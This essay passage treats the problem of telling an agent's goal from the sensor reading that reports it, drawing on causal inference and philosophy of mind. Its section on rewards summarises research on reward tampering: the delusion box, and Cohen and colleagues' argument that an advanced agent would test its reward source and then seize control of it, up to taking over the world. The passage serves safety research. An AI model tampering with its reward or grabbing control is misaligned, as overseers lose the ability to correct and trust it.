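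Other recent work reduces the number or precision of the interventions required. *Beyond identifiability* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, about $\log d$ environments are enough for $d$ latent variables, even if nobody knows which variables each environment disturbs. This is possible because one environment may disturb many variables at once. With ten environments, for example, there are 1,024 possible patterns of which environments disturb a variable, enough to give each of a thousand variables its own. Needing fewer environments does not help a tester who can't produce one that changes the reading separately from the room temperature.

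*Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) recovers the causal graph without requiring interventions on single variables, but each recovered variable may be a mixture of the true variable and some of its direct causes. Since the room temperature directly causes the reading, a recovered "reading" might be partly room temperature. A tester who used it as a candidate goal would not know which of the two the agent was responding to.

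*A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) distinguishes two levels of recovery. At the finer level, each learned variable corresponds to one true variable, apart from its name and scale. At the coarser level, only groups of variables correspond, and the method can't distinguish the members within a group. When the room temperature and its reading are tied, a tester can reach the coarser level at best. The data may show that the agent responds to something in the group, but not which member.

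## An outcome and the sensor reading that reports it

The causal chain from heater to room to thermometer ends at the caretaker, who sees the needle and decides what to do. When two candidate goals lie on such a chain, the *proximal target* is the one nearer to the agent, here the reading, and the *distal target* is the one farther away, here the room temperature. An experiment can clearly show which of the two the caretaker reacts to, but that gives no evidence about which one the caretaker wants.

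### What the caretaker reacts to

One variable *screens off* a second from a third when, once the first is known, the second tells nothing more about the third. For the caretaker next door, who sees only the dial, the reading screens off the room temperature from the choice:

$$P(\text{choice} \mid \text{reading, room}) = P(\text{choice} \mid \text{reading}).$$

A tester can check this by secretly warming the thermometer's bulb with a lamp or cooling it with an ice pack:

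| Room temperature | Reading | Cause of any mismatch | Caretaker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | none | heater on |
| 15 | 21 | lamp | heater off |
| 21 | 15 | ice pack | heater on |
| 21 | 21 | none | heater off |

The choice follows the reading in all four rows. An invariance method with the current room temperature and the current reading as predictors would return the reading, with high confidence given enough data. This result would not separate the two goals, although it looks like progress over the empty output that ICP gives in a tie. The caretaker uses the dial for every decision under either goal, so the table would be the same for both.

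Suppose an agent sees only a reading $r$ and takes the option $a$ with the highest expected utility $\mathbb{E}[U \mid r, a]$. The utility $U$ may depend on the room, the reading, the electricity bill or anything else. On two days with the same reading, the agent has the same information and so makes the same choice, even if the room is colder on one of them. The reading therefore screens off the room's temperature from the agent's choice whatever the agent wants, so observing this gives a tester no reason to favour the reading as the goal.

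Inferring goals this way would also lead to the absurd conclusion that the caretaker, like every other creature with nerves, wants certain nerve signals. Between the needle and the caretaker's hand are further links, such as the pattern of light on the retina and the signals in the optic nerve, and each screens off the links before it.

### A test with the link broken

A test can separate the two goals only if the agent knows that the link between outcome and reading is broken and can affect either one. The tester could cut the wire between the bulb and the needle, fit a knob that sets the needle by hand, and show the caretaker both changes. On a cold day, the heater now brings the room to 21 degrees but leaves the needle at 15, while the knob brings the needle to 21 but leaves the room at 15. If the caretaker may use only the heater or only the knob, the two goals lead to different choices.

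| Caretaker | Link intact | Link broken |
|---|---|---|
| wants a warm room | heater | heater |
| wants the needle at 21 | heater | knob |
| wants both | heater | whichever matters more |
| heats out of habit when the needle is low | heater | heater, even after the room is warm |

The last row is a reason to keep watching the caretaker after the first choice. A caretaker who wants the room at 21 degrees will turn the heater off once the room feels warm enough, while one who acts out of habit will leave it on because the needle never moves.

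If the caretaker does not know about the cut wire, the experiment is another version of the ice pack and the lamp. If the caretaker knows, wants the needle at 21 and has only the heater, there is no reason to act. The tester then has to interpret inaction, which could also mean the caretaker is asleep. If the knob is available as well, each goal leads to a visible action. The tester must also rule out other reasons to care about the temperature or the reading. For example, a caretaker whose employer checks a log of the readings may turn the knob to keep the job.

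If the tester can reach neither this test nor any other environment that separates the two goals, the symmetry result applies. The goals would still lead to different choices with the knob, but the tester cannot observe those choices, and the caretaker's reaction to the needle does not favour the needle goal over the other.

The same difficulty arises when a means always produces its end. Suppose the tenants are comfortable exactly when the room is at 21 degrees. The caretaker may want a warm room for its own sake or only for the tenants' comfort. To find out, the tester could give the tenants heated blankets, tell the caretaker that they are now comfortable at 15 degrees, and see whether the heating continues. The thermometer is a special case, because a caretaker who wants the needle at 21 warms the room as a means to that end, and the knob is an easier means.

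### The distality problem

Philosophers of mind face a related question about perception. When someone sees a dog, both the dog and a dog-shaped pattern on the retina cause a certain state in that person's brain. Why is the state about the dog and not the pattern? Schulte (2022), in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, calls this the distality problem and considers it a major one for naturalistic theories of content, which try to explain what mental states are about using notions such as causes and biological functions.

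Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* shows how the problem arises even for the simple theory that a mental state is about whatever reliably causes it. When someone sees a dog, the pattern on the retina causes the mental state as reliably as the dog does, so the theory cannot rule out that the state is about the pattern. More refined theories appeal to function. Certain cells in a toad's midbrain fire when a worm passes. The philosopher Karen Neander holds that these cells represent worms, or something close to worms, because the toad has a mechanism with the function of making them fire in response to worms. But the mechanism also has the function of making them fire in response to worm-shaped retinal patterns.

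Neander's own solution is that the worm is the content because the retinal pattern carries information about the worm, but the worm carries none about the retinal pattern. Schulte objected with an imaginary insect that turns red when it eats potassium. Toads need potassium and snap at only the red insects. Redness carries information about potassium, so Neander's rule implies that the toad sees the insect as a "potassium-rich snack", although she believes that perception represents surface properties such as shape and colour.

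Schulte's alternative relies on *constancy mechanisms*, which let a perceiver track a stable feature of an object while the sensory input varies widely. A tennis ball seems to stay the same size as it flies away, although its image on the retina shrinks. Many different images produce the same perception of size, so the perception can't be about any single image, and the obvious remaining candidate is the size of the ball. To rule out content of the form "this image, or that one, or a third, and so on," Schulte adds that the content must be the most natural cause, meaning the least disjunctive one. If several causes are equally natural, as with redness and potassium, the content is the most immediate of them.

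One of Garson's three objections is that constancy mechanisms are only a special case of a proposal Fred Dretske made in 1986. According to Dretske, an organism with a single detector, such as a bacterium that finds north with an internal magnet, has no determinate distal content. An animal that can detect a snake by sight or by sound has determinate distal content, because either kind of input produces the same internal state. Schulte uses the same argument but restricts it to constancy mechanisms, which, as far as Garson can tell, work within one sense. Garson finds no argument for that restriction. Schulte could answer that he only set out to explain sensory perception, but Garson prefers the more general theory.

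Garson also considers the naturalness condition ad hoc, because it rules out long lists by stipulation. Dretske instead pointed out that some animals learn new signs. A kangaroo rat that knows rattlesnakes by sight and sound may come to recognise their smell, so no fixed list of sensory patterns describes what its internal state responds to over time. Garson also argues that the red insect does not raise the distality problem, because "red speck" and "potassium-rich snack" describe the same insect, and the dispute is only about which of its properties the toad represents.

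Schulte replied that these criticisms fail and that Dretske's alternative has serious problems. Dretske's answer to the list of sensory patterns is at best partial because, according to Garson, it covers only animals that can learn new signs. In *Disjunction and distality*, Roche (2019) examines theories that define content purely through probabilities and causes, and reports that none of 8 basic versions and 240 hybrids solves both the problems of distality and disjunctive content.

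Dretske's idea is only partly useful for studying goals. Suppose the caretaker turns on the heater when the needle is low, when frost forms on the inside of the window, and when the tenants complain, and learns new signs of cold. This is good evidence that the caretaker keeps track of the room temperature, but weaker evidence that the caretaker wants a warm room. A caretaker who wanted the needle at 21 might watch for frost too, since a cold room means that the needle will soon fall. A theory of perception could therefore establish that the caretaker's beliefs are about the room and still leave open whether the caretaker's desire is about the room or the dial.

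### When the reward itself is a candidate

In reinforcement learning, a program receives a numerical reward as it acts and learns which actions lead to more of it. The program's designers usually intend the reward to measure something else, such as how clean a house is. The reward is then a kind of sensor reading, and the program could end up pursuing the reward instead of a clean house.

In an early thought experiment, Ring and Orseau (*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, 2011) place a "delusion box" between such a program and its surroundings. Everything the program observes passes through the box. The box initially leaves the observations unchanged, but the program can set it to change them in any way.

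A reinforcement-learning agent would program the box to deliver the maximum reward of 1 at every step. To see when, let $p$ be the probability that the agent gives to the existence of the box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth more than $p$ per step. Not using it is worth less than $p\bar r + (1-p)$, even if the agent would get the full reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box by the time

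$$p > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}.$$

If the agent otherwise expects an average reward of 0.5, it needs to be about 67 per cent sure that the box exists.

Ring and Orseau argue that two other agents would also use the box. One wants to reach a goal defined by its observations, and would program the box to display the required observations. The other wants to predict its inputs correctly, and would use the box to make them predictable. A fourth agent, which wants to learn as much as possible about its environment, would not keep using the box, because the box hides the environment from it. The three agents that use the box all have goals defined by their inputs, so their behaviour follows from the goals that Ring and Orseau gave them. In the terms used by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues in *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, such an agent can have an instrumental goal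 to tamper with its reward process. We cannot infer from the box whether a machine trained in the real world would acquire such a goal.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent that had to work out its goal from reward would probably acquire two candidate goals, the reward itself and whatever the designers send the reward to indicate. They claim that the agent can never distinguish the two. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with the example of a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 correctly stating how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number in the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward.

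The agent can explain its past rewards in at least two ways. On the distal hypothesis, the reward equals the number on the box. On the proximal hypothesis, it equals the number that the camera sees. Both fit perfectly as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera. Cohen's argument then rests on six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as people would.
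2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and therefore values information that would show which hypothesis is right.
3. It does not find the distal hypothesis far more plausible than the proximal one from the start.
4. It can test the two hypotheses at little cost.
5. It has enough options that some plan would give it lasting control over its reward, which Cohen thinks would mean taking over the world.
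6. It can defeat less capable opponents who try to stop it, if winning is possible at all.

Given the first four assumptions, the agent will run a test, such as holding a piece of paper with 0.9 written on it in front of the camera while the box displays 0.6. The reward is then 0.9, which refutes the distal hypothesis. No test of this kind can refute the proximal hypothesis, because the number on the box reaches the agent only through the camera. The agent concludes that the number the camera sees is what matters, and the last two assumptions imply that it will secure control of that number. Unlike the knob test, which reveals a goal the caretaker already has, the paper test helps to determine the agent's goal, and it always favours the proximal target.

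The designers could tell the agent that rewards from the piece of paper do not count by holding up such papers during training and pressing a button each time to cancel the reward. But the agent can then adopt a slightly longer proximal hypothesis, that its reward is the number the camera sees when nobody is pressing the button. Cohen thinks enough such corrections might make the proximal hypothesis so complicated that the agent would disregard it, and he would like researchers to study whether that is feasible.

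Arbital proposes a similar remedy for its machine that should put apricots on a plate. As the machine's options grow, a second signal marks rewards obtained without a real apricot. The designers later turn off this signal and check whether the machine still avoids such rewards. In a comment on the page, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky worries that this may only train the machine not to tamper with the reward. He suggests a further case in which somebody else begins to tamper with the reward button. He would expect a machine that had identified the apricot as its goal to keep making apricots more reliably than one that had only learned not to tamper.

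### Objections to the argument about reward

Some objections concern how many agents satisfy the assumptions. Cohen accepts two exceptions. The first is chess programs. The hypothesis "winning gives reward" is much simpler than one that includes a planet, a computer on it and a program that evaluates the game, so a chess program would not test the more complex one. Agents that work in the physical world, however, already need detailed models of cameras and computers, so the proximal hypothesis adds little complexity for them. The second exception is an agent that cares only about its next few rewards, which would have little reason to give up any of them for a test. Cohen has also designed an agent that violates the assumption about rational planning, but he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it.

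Alex Turner raises a more basic objection in *Reward is not the optimization target*. As the interviewer on Hear This Idea puts it, training uses reward to select among programs, and the selected program need not want reward or even know that it exists. The interviewer compares this to breeding from the dog in each litter that is best at some task, which makes the dogs better at the task without teaching any of them to want a treat.

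Cohen replies that the word "reward" causes confusion here and that the argument does not need it. To do well, an agent that must play one unfamiliar video game after another has to find out early in each game what counts as success, so it must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about its goal. The agent may be able to interfere with this observation, whatever we call it. Cohen also doubts that a system could obtain far more reward than any human "without trying". He grants that a narrowly trained program may simply want to win at chess, but says that this is the same as believing that reward comes from winning.

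The video-game reply is convincing for agents that must keep learning what to aim for after training. Turner's objection still has force for an agent whose goal is fixed by the end of training, because such an agent may never treat the reward as evidence about anything. The objection weakens the prediction that the agent will tamper with the camera, but it does not establish that the agent has the intended goal. A program that pursued the number on the box would have earned the same reward as one that pursued the number at the camera in every episode in which the two numbers agreed, so selection by reward could have produced either.

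### Corrupted rewards

Suppose, however, that an agent does want what its designers intended and uses the reward only as evidence. Can it learn what to do if the reward may be wrong? Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, prove that without further assumptions it cannot. In their model, every state $s$ of the world has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1. A corruption function $C_s$ turns it into the reward that the agent observes:

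$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big).$$

Where the sensor works, $C_s$ leaves the true reward unchanged. In one of their examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. In the shower, $C_s$ turns every true reward into 1.

The proof uses a mirror image. Take any world and replace each true reward by $\dot R^-(s) = 1 - \dot R(s)$, so that good states become bad and vice versa. Also replace the corruption function by $C^-_s(x) = C_s(1-x)$. The two changes cancel:

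$$C^-_s\big(\dot R^-(s)\big) = C_s\big(1 - (1 - \dot R(s))\big) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big).$$

The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds and therefore behaves in the same way in both.

Everitt and colleagues measure performance by *regret*, the difference between the true reward an agent collects and the most that it could have collected. Suppose that over $t$ steps in the original world the best possible total is $M$, the worst is $m$, and the agent gets $G$. Its regret is $M - G$. In the mirrored world it gets $t - G$, while the best possible total is $t - m$, so its regret there is $G - m$. The two regrets add up to $M - m$, and at least one of them must be half of that or more. Applying this to the world in which $M - m$ is largest gives the theorem. For any policy $\pi$, starting state $s_0$ and number of steps $t$,

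$$\text{Reg}(\mathcal{M}, \pi, s_0, t) \ \ge\ \tfrac12 \max_{\check\pi} \text{Reg}(\mathcal{M}, \check\pi, s_0, t),$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the class of possible worlds and $\text{Reg}$ is the regret in the worst of them. No way of learning can reduce the worst-case regret to less than half that of the worst policy.

For example, the robot might choose between the shower, where it observes a reward of 1, and the kitchen, where it observes 0. Either both observations are correct or both are reversed. If the robot spends 100 steps in the shower, its regret is 0 if the observations are correct and 100 if they are reversed. If it splits the 100 steps equally between the two rooms, its regret is 50 either way, and no other policy has a lower worst-case regret.

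Everitt and colleagues do not find the theorem surprising, since it allows any relation between true and observed reward. They therefore add favourable assumptions: the designers guarantee that certain states are safe, at most $q$ of the remaining $n$ risky states are corrupt, many of the risky states have a high true reward, and the agent can move freely between states and stay in any of them. Even so, for any $q$ of at least 2, there are classes of worlds in which the average regret per step approaches $1 - 1/n$, or 0.9 with ten risky states, both for an agent that maximises observed reward and for one that maximises expected true reward.

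The result for the second agent is less intuitive because this agent has the right goal. It explores, settles on the state that seems best given its initial beliefs, and stays there. But its observations are also compatible with a world in which that state has the lowest true reward and the state with the lowest observed reward has the highest. This requires only two corrupt states. Like the caretaker next door, the agent wants the outcome but has no way to check the reading.

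### Feedback from other states

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state. If the shower breaks the sensor, every observation of the shower's value comes from a broken sensor. Everitt and colleagues propose *decoupled feedback*, which lets an agent in one state receive information about the value of another. The agent might watch a human supervisor choose between states, learn from stories, or occasionally receive a careful human evaluation of a situation.

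An example with two states illustrates the benefit. Each state's true reward is 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one state is corrupt.

| Type of feedback | What the agent observes | True rewards that remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 for the first state while in it, 1 for the second while in it | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | 0 for the first and 1 for the second, from both states | (0, 1) |

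With ordinary feedback, either observation could be the false one. With decoupled feedback, any answer other than (0, 1) would require both states to give the agent false feedback, which the assumption rules out.

The general theorem requires that the agent can observe the value of every state either from a safe state or from more than $2q$ states, where $q$ is the maximum number of corrupt states. If at most two states are corrupt, five viewpoints are enough, because at least three of them give the correct value and the agent can follow the majority. If the agent can also get from any state to any other, it can learn all the true rewards in a finite expected time. The average regret per step then falls to zero for an agent that pursues the true reward.

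Decoupled feedback escapes the no-free-lunch theorem only because corruption is limited. The limit rules out the mirrored world, in which every viewpoint would have to misreport consistently. Without the limit, the theorem applies again, because the agent cannot tell a world with no corruption from one in which all states give it consistent but false information. Five thermometers with the same fault, for example, can agree on the wrong temperature. Everitt and colleagues consider the limit plausible for sensor faults, which depend on where the agent is and not on which state it is observing. They think a supervisor who makes systematic mistakes probably calls for different assumptions.

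This positive result is compatible with Cohen and colleagues' argument, because it concerns an agent that already wants the true reward and treats every report as evidence of it. An agent that still had to work out its goal could explain the same data by supposing that its reward is whatever value most of the reports give. An agent that adopted this explanation would behave like one with the intended goal until it found a way to change most of the reports at once.

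## Disjunctive targets and redrawn variables

When two features always occur together, an agent may be pursuing one, the other, or some combination. A *disjunctive target* is one thing or another, or one thing in some circumstances and another elsewhere. A tester who cannot separate the features also cannot rule out such combinations, which often far outnumber the features.

### A coin and a wall

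Suppose an agent plays a video game in which it runs to the right through each level. A coin always lies against the wall at the end of the level, so the agent touches both or neither. It may want the coin, the wall, at least one of them, or both. The table shows which outcomes count as success for each target.

| Outcome | coin | wall | coin or wall | coin and wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| touches both | yes | yes | yes | yes |
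| touches neither | no | no | no | no |
| touches only the coin | yes | no | yes | no |
| touches only the wall | no | yes | yes | no |

In the original levels the agent can only touch both the coin and the wall or touch neither, so each outcome satisfies either all four targets or none. To offer the coin alone, the tester can move it to the middle of a level, fence off the wall, and let the agent learn of the change. An agent that wants "coin" or "coin or wall" will fetch the coin, but one that wants "wall" or "coin and wall" has no reason to. To offer the wall alone, the tester can remove the coin. An agent that wants "wall" or "coin or wall" will still run to the end, and the others have no reason to.

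Identifying the target requires both tests. An agent that fetches the lone coin but ignores the bare wall wants the coin. One that goes for each when it appears alone wants "coin or wall", and one that ignores each wants "coin and wall".

A tester might instead put the coin at one end of a level and the wall at the other, and give the agent time to reach only one. An agent whose target is "coin or wall" succeeds at either end, and one whose target is "coin and wall" fails at either end, so neither agent has a reason to prefer one end. If the agent goes to the coin once, the tester can rule out only "wall". If it goes to each end about half the time over many trials, the tester can rule out "coin" and "wall" but cannot tell "coin or wall" from "coin and wall".

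In general, a yes-or-no target counts each possible outcome as a success or a failure. Suppose the tester knows how the target counts every outcome within reach, and $k$ outcomes remain out of reach. Each of those could be a success or a failure, so

$$2^k$$

targets agree on everything the tester can observe. Each newly reachable outcome halves the number. In the game, it falls from four to two with one of the tests, and to one with both.

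If $m$ features always occur together, feasible interventions can produce only two of their $2^m$ combinations, "all" and "none". The number of combinations they can't produce therefore grows quickly with $m$.

| Features that always occur together | Combinations out of reach | Targets that agree so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 64 |
| 4 | 14 | 16,384 |
| 5 | 30 | 1,073,741,824 |

With five features, a tester who produced ten of the missing combinations would still have more than a million targets left. Most of these are odd, such as the target of having exactly three of the five features. But the symmetry result applies to all of them, so no invariance method can reject a target for being odd.

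### Grue

Some environments are out of reach only because they lie in the future. Nelson Goodman built a puzzle on this in *Fact, Fiction and Forecast* (1955). He called a thing *grue* if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen date, such as 1 January 2030, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the second implies that any emerald nobody examines before 2030 is blue.

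An agent's target could have the same form, such as "the coin until the end of 2029 and the wall from then on". The tester can refute this target by waiting, but that leaves targets that switch later, such as in 2031, and there are infinitely many of these however long the tester waits.

Goodman argued that the date in the definition of "grue" is no reason to dismiss it, because "green" also needs a date if it is defined using "grue" and a second word, *bleen*. A thing is bleen if it is blue and someone examines it before the date, or if it is green and nobody does. For a speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", a thing is green if someone examines it before 2030 and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen. Attempts to justify preferring "green" appeal to simplicity or to how people measure colour, and both reasons come from outside the record of examined emeralds.

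### Dogs and distant foxes

Philosophers of mind face a similar difficulty about what mental states represent. Suppose someone has the same mental state when they see a dog and when they mistake a distant fox for a dog. If the state represents dogs, it is wrong about the fox, but if it represents "a dog or a distant fox", it is correct both times. Always using the broader reading would make error impossible, because the state would then represent anything that caused it. People do mistake foxes for dogs, so a theory that always uses the broader reading must be wrong.

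This is the *disjunction problem*. Roche and Elliott Sober note that philosophers usually associate it with Jerry Fodor, although Dretske had described its essence earlier. Fodor's 1984 version targets theories on which a state represents whatever it correlates with. If dogs cause some occurrences of a state and foxes cause others, the state correlates better with "dog or fox" than with either alone. Such a theory therefore implies that the state represents "dog or fox" and that it is not in error when a fox causes it.

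An observer can do the same with goals. If an agent runs to a bare wall, it may want coins and have wrongly expected to find one there, or it may want "coin or wall" and have succeeded. An observer who adds every apparent failure to the target can describe any agent as always successful. The observer can't use this description to predict what the agent will do, because they extend it only after seeing what the agent did.

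Dretske answered in 1981 that what a state is about depends only on what causes it during a training period. If only dogs cause the state while a child is learning to recognise them, the state comes to be about dogs, and if a fox causes it years later, the child has made an error. This does not help if the candidates coincide during training. If an agent learned to play only in levels with the coin against the wall, its training fits all four targets.

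Fodor's own answer compares two causal links. Distant foxes cause the state only because they look like dogs, so if dogs stopped causing it, foxes would too. But if foxes stopped causing it, dogs still would. Likewise, if an agent runs to walls only because it expects coins there, breaking the link between coins and running would also end the running to walls. This comparison gives a clear reason to prefer "coin", but it depends on what would happen if coins and walls were separated, which someone testing tied candidates cannot observe.

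### Theories that use only probabilities

Roche and Sober ask whether probabilities alone could determine what a perceptual belief is about. Let $B$ be the claim that the belief state occurs at a given time. A purely probabilistic theory uses only a list of the state's possible causes and a probability distribution over them and $B$ to select the belief's content from the list. The probabilities are objective facts about the world, not anyone's degrees of belief.

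In their version of the disjunction problem, the candidates are $X$ ("a dog"), $Y$ ("a distant fox") and "$X$ or $Y$". They assume that $X$ and $Y$ never hold together, that sometimes neither holds, and that each sometimes accompanies the state. In their version of the distality problem, which concerns near and far causes, the candidates are three links of a causal chain that ends in the state. Each link makes the later ones more probable and screens off the links before it from everything after it. A theory handles a problem if it selects only the intended candidate for at least one distribution that meets these conditions.

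They begin with eight theories, each of which gives a condition for the state to be about $X$:

| Theory | The state is about $X$ if and only if | Handles disjunction | Handles distality |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | $\Pr(X \mid B) = 1$ | no | no |
| T2 | $\Pr(B \mid X) = 1$ | yes | no |
| T3 | $\Pr(X \mid B) > \Pr(X)$ | yes | no |
| T4 | $\Pr(B \mid X) > \Pr(B)$ | yes | no |
| T5 | $\Pr(X \mid B)$ is higher than for any rival | no | yes |
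| T6 | $\Pr(B \mid X)$ is higher than for any rival | yes | no |
| T7 | $\Pr(X \mid B) - \Pr(X)$ is higher than for any rival | yes | no |
| T8 | $\Pr(B \mid X) - \Pr(B)$ is higher than for any rival | yes | no |

T3 and T4 are equivalent, which leaves seven distinct theories. Joining the conditions of two or more of them with "and" gives $2^7 - 7 - 1 = 120$ hybrids, and joining them with "or" gives another 120. None of the 240 hybrids handles both problems.

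T5 fails the disjunction problem because a disjunction is more probable than either part. If foxes sometimes accompany the state, then

$$\Pr(X \text{ or } Y \mid B) = \Pr(X \mid B) + \Pr(Y \mid B) > \Pr(X \mid B).$$

T1 fails because the same foxes keep the probability of a dog below 1, but the other theories can select the dog. In Roche and Sober's example, a dog always produces the state, while a distant fox does so about 15 per cent of the time. The state raises the probability of a dog from 0.175 to 0.392 but lowers the probability of "a dog or a distant fox" from 0.824 to 0.608.

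Most theories fail the distality problem because screening off favours the nearer cause. Let $C$ be the pattern that a dog produces on the retina. Then

$$\Pr(B \mid X) = \Pr(C \mid X)\Pr(B \mid C) + \Pr(\text{not } C \mid X)\Pr(B \mid \text{not } C).$$

This is an average of two probabilities, and the larger one is $\Pr(B \mid C)$. The conditions exclude the case in which dogs always produce the retinal pattern, so the state is less probable given the dog than given the pattern. T6 and T8 therefore select the pattern, and T2 rejects the dog. T5 can avoid this because it uses the probability of each cause given the state. In an example from Roche and Sober, these probabilities are 0.676 for the intended cause, 0.637 for the more distant one and 0.632 for the nearer one.

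They then try other measures. Replacing conditional probability with the statistician's correlation coefficient solves the disjunction problem but not the distality problem, and so does a measure based on mutual information. One odd measure, however, solves both. It scores each candidate by

$$\Pr(X \mid B)^2 - \Pr(X)^2$$

and selects the highest score. Roche and Sober call it "rather strange-looking", and ask why one should square the probabilities instead of raising them to the third or fourth power.

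The squared measure fails a stricter version of the disjunction problem, in which dogs and distant foxes must each make the state more probable. One would expect this of causes, but it is false of the fox in the example above, where the state is less likely than usual when a fox is present. Write $p$ and $q$ for the probabilities of the dog and the fox given the state, and $p_0$ and $q_0$ for their ordinary probabilities. The score of the disjunction is then

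$$(p+q)^2 - (p_0+q_0)^2 = (p^2 - p_0^2) + (q^2 - q_0^2) + 2(pq - p_0q_0).$$

Since $p > p_0$ and $q > q_0$, all three terms on the right are positive. The first two are the scores of the dog and the fox, so the disjunction always scores higher than either.

These failures are more informative than the successes, because a theory that fails does so for every distribution that meets the conditions, while one that passes may pass only with a distribution that never occurs in nature. Roche and Sober have examined only some of the possible purely probabilistic theories, so they do not conclude that the approach is hopeless.

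Exact coincidence is a harder problem, and their conditions exclude it. Their dogs and foxes never appear together, and their retinal pattern sometimes fails to follow the dog. If the coin and the wall always occur together, then "coin", "wall", "coin or wall" and "coin and wall" are equally probable when the state is present and equally probable when it is absent. Under T1 to T4, either all four pass or none does. T5 to T8 and the squared measure require one candidate to score higher than the rest, but all four score the same. No other formula would separate them, because any formula gives equal results for equal probabilities. If the true distribution includes rare occasions on which the coin or the wall occurs without the other, the probabilities do differ, but a tester who cannot observe those occasions cannot measure the difference.

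### One system, two sets of variables

Whether a target looks simple or compound depends on which variables the tester starts with. In the truth table, "coin" and "wall" look simple and the others look compound. Spirtes's *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* shows that one causal system can have two descriptions, with different variables, that translate into each other without loss.

His main example consists of two particles on a line, at positions $P_1$ and $P_2$. Each stays where it is unless something moves it. Now define

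$$C = 2P_1 + P_2, \qquad D = P_1 + 2P_2.$$

Anyone who knows $C$ and $D$ can recover the positions, since $P_1 = (2C - D)/3$ and $P_2 = (2D - C)/3$. The causal laws also have the same form in both descriptions, because $C$ and $D$ keep their values until something changes them.

Which actions change only one variable depends on the description. Suppose the particles are at 2 and 3, so $C = 7$ and $D = 8$.

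| Action | $P_1$ | $P_2$ | $C$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| move the first particle to 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| set $C$ to 4 and leave $D$ alone | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Moving one particle changes both $C$ and $D$, and changing only $C$ moves both particles. Whether an action affects a single variable therefore depends on what other variables are in the description.

Redrawing the variables also changes the statistics. If the two positions are independent and each has variance 1, then $C$ and $D$ each have variance 5 and a correlation of 0.8. Neither causes the other, and no hidden cause affects both. The positions don't cause $C$ and $D$ either, because $C$ and $D$ describe the same facts in other terms. Someone using a standard method of causal inference would still look for a cause behind the correlation. In another of Spirtes's examples, one variable causes another,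 but the redrawn variables appear to cause each other.

The same can happen with yes-or-no variables. We can replace "wall" with "match", which is "yes" if the agent touches both the coin and the wall or touches neither. No information is lost, because coin and match together determine the wall. But the target "wall" now becomes "the coin if there is a match, and no coin if there is not", which looks as contrived as grue. Translation only changes which targets have short descriptions. It cannot create or remove a tie, because the outcomes stay the same.

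Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extends Spirtes's result to linear structural equation models in general, where each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise. He takes the result to suggest that there may be no "correct" set of causal variables, and examines how far the ability to intervene, or a preference for simpler systems, can help choose a set.

### What interventions can settle

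Physics gives a good reason to prefer the positions of the two particles. Each particle occupies its own region of space, and an experimenter can push one without touching the other. To change $C$ without changing $D$, the experimenter would have to move both particles at the same instant, each by an amount that depends on the other. Spirtes points out that no mechanism could do this reliably without a signal faster than light.

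He doubts that this reasoning extends to most of the systems that scientists study. Inflation and gross domestic product do not occupy separate regions of space, and neither do intelligence and personality. The theory of causal inference also does not require that anyone can perform an intervention deliberately or reliably, since its predictions apply to accidental ones too. People who pass a law or give a drug often do not know in advance which variable they are changing.

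The room shows how the choice of variables affects the description of an experiment. Let the offset be the reading minus the room temperature. Any two of the three quantities determine the third, so there are three possible pairs:

| Action | Changes in "room, reading" | Changes in "room, offset" | Changes in "reading, offset" |
|---|---|---|---|
| heater warms the room by 6 degrees | both | room | reading |
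| lamp raises the reading by 6 degrees | reading | offset | both |

If we prefer variables we can change one at a time, "room, offset" is the best pair for a tester with a heater and a lamp. But this preference concerns how we describe the room. The caretaker may still want a certain reading, even though this description makes the reading the sum of two other variables. If the tester has only the heater, the offset never changes, so the room temperature and the reading change together under any of the three descriptions.

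Deciding what counts as an intervention is a further problem. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) illustrates it with two correlated quantities, $A$ and $B$. One person believes that $A$ causes $B$ and predicts that setting $B$ to 5 will leave $A$ unchanged. Another person does something that makes $B$ equal to 5, and $A$ moves to 1. The first person replies that this was not an intervention on $B$ alone, because it also changed $A$.

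If only actions that leave $A$ unchanged count as interventions on $B$, the prediction is true by definition, even if $B$ actually causes $A$. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that on this natural interpretation, every causal network that fits the passive observations also fits the results of every experiment. They also prove that any interpretation meeting four intuitive requirements is circular in this way. They then examine five interpretations that avoid the circularity and allow experiments to refute a model, though each gives up at least one of the requirements. A tester should therefore decide which physical actions count as changing only the thermometer's reading, such as switching on a lamp beside the bulb, before seeing how the caretaker responds.

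In a 2013 abstract listed on Caltech's *causal & statistical inference* page, Eberhardt argues that experiments cannot establish causal structure without substantive assumptions. He gives an example in which the structure remains uncertain even after every possible experiment.

### Criteria for choosing variables

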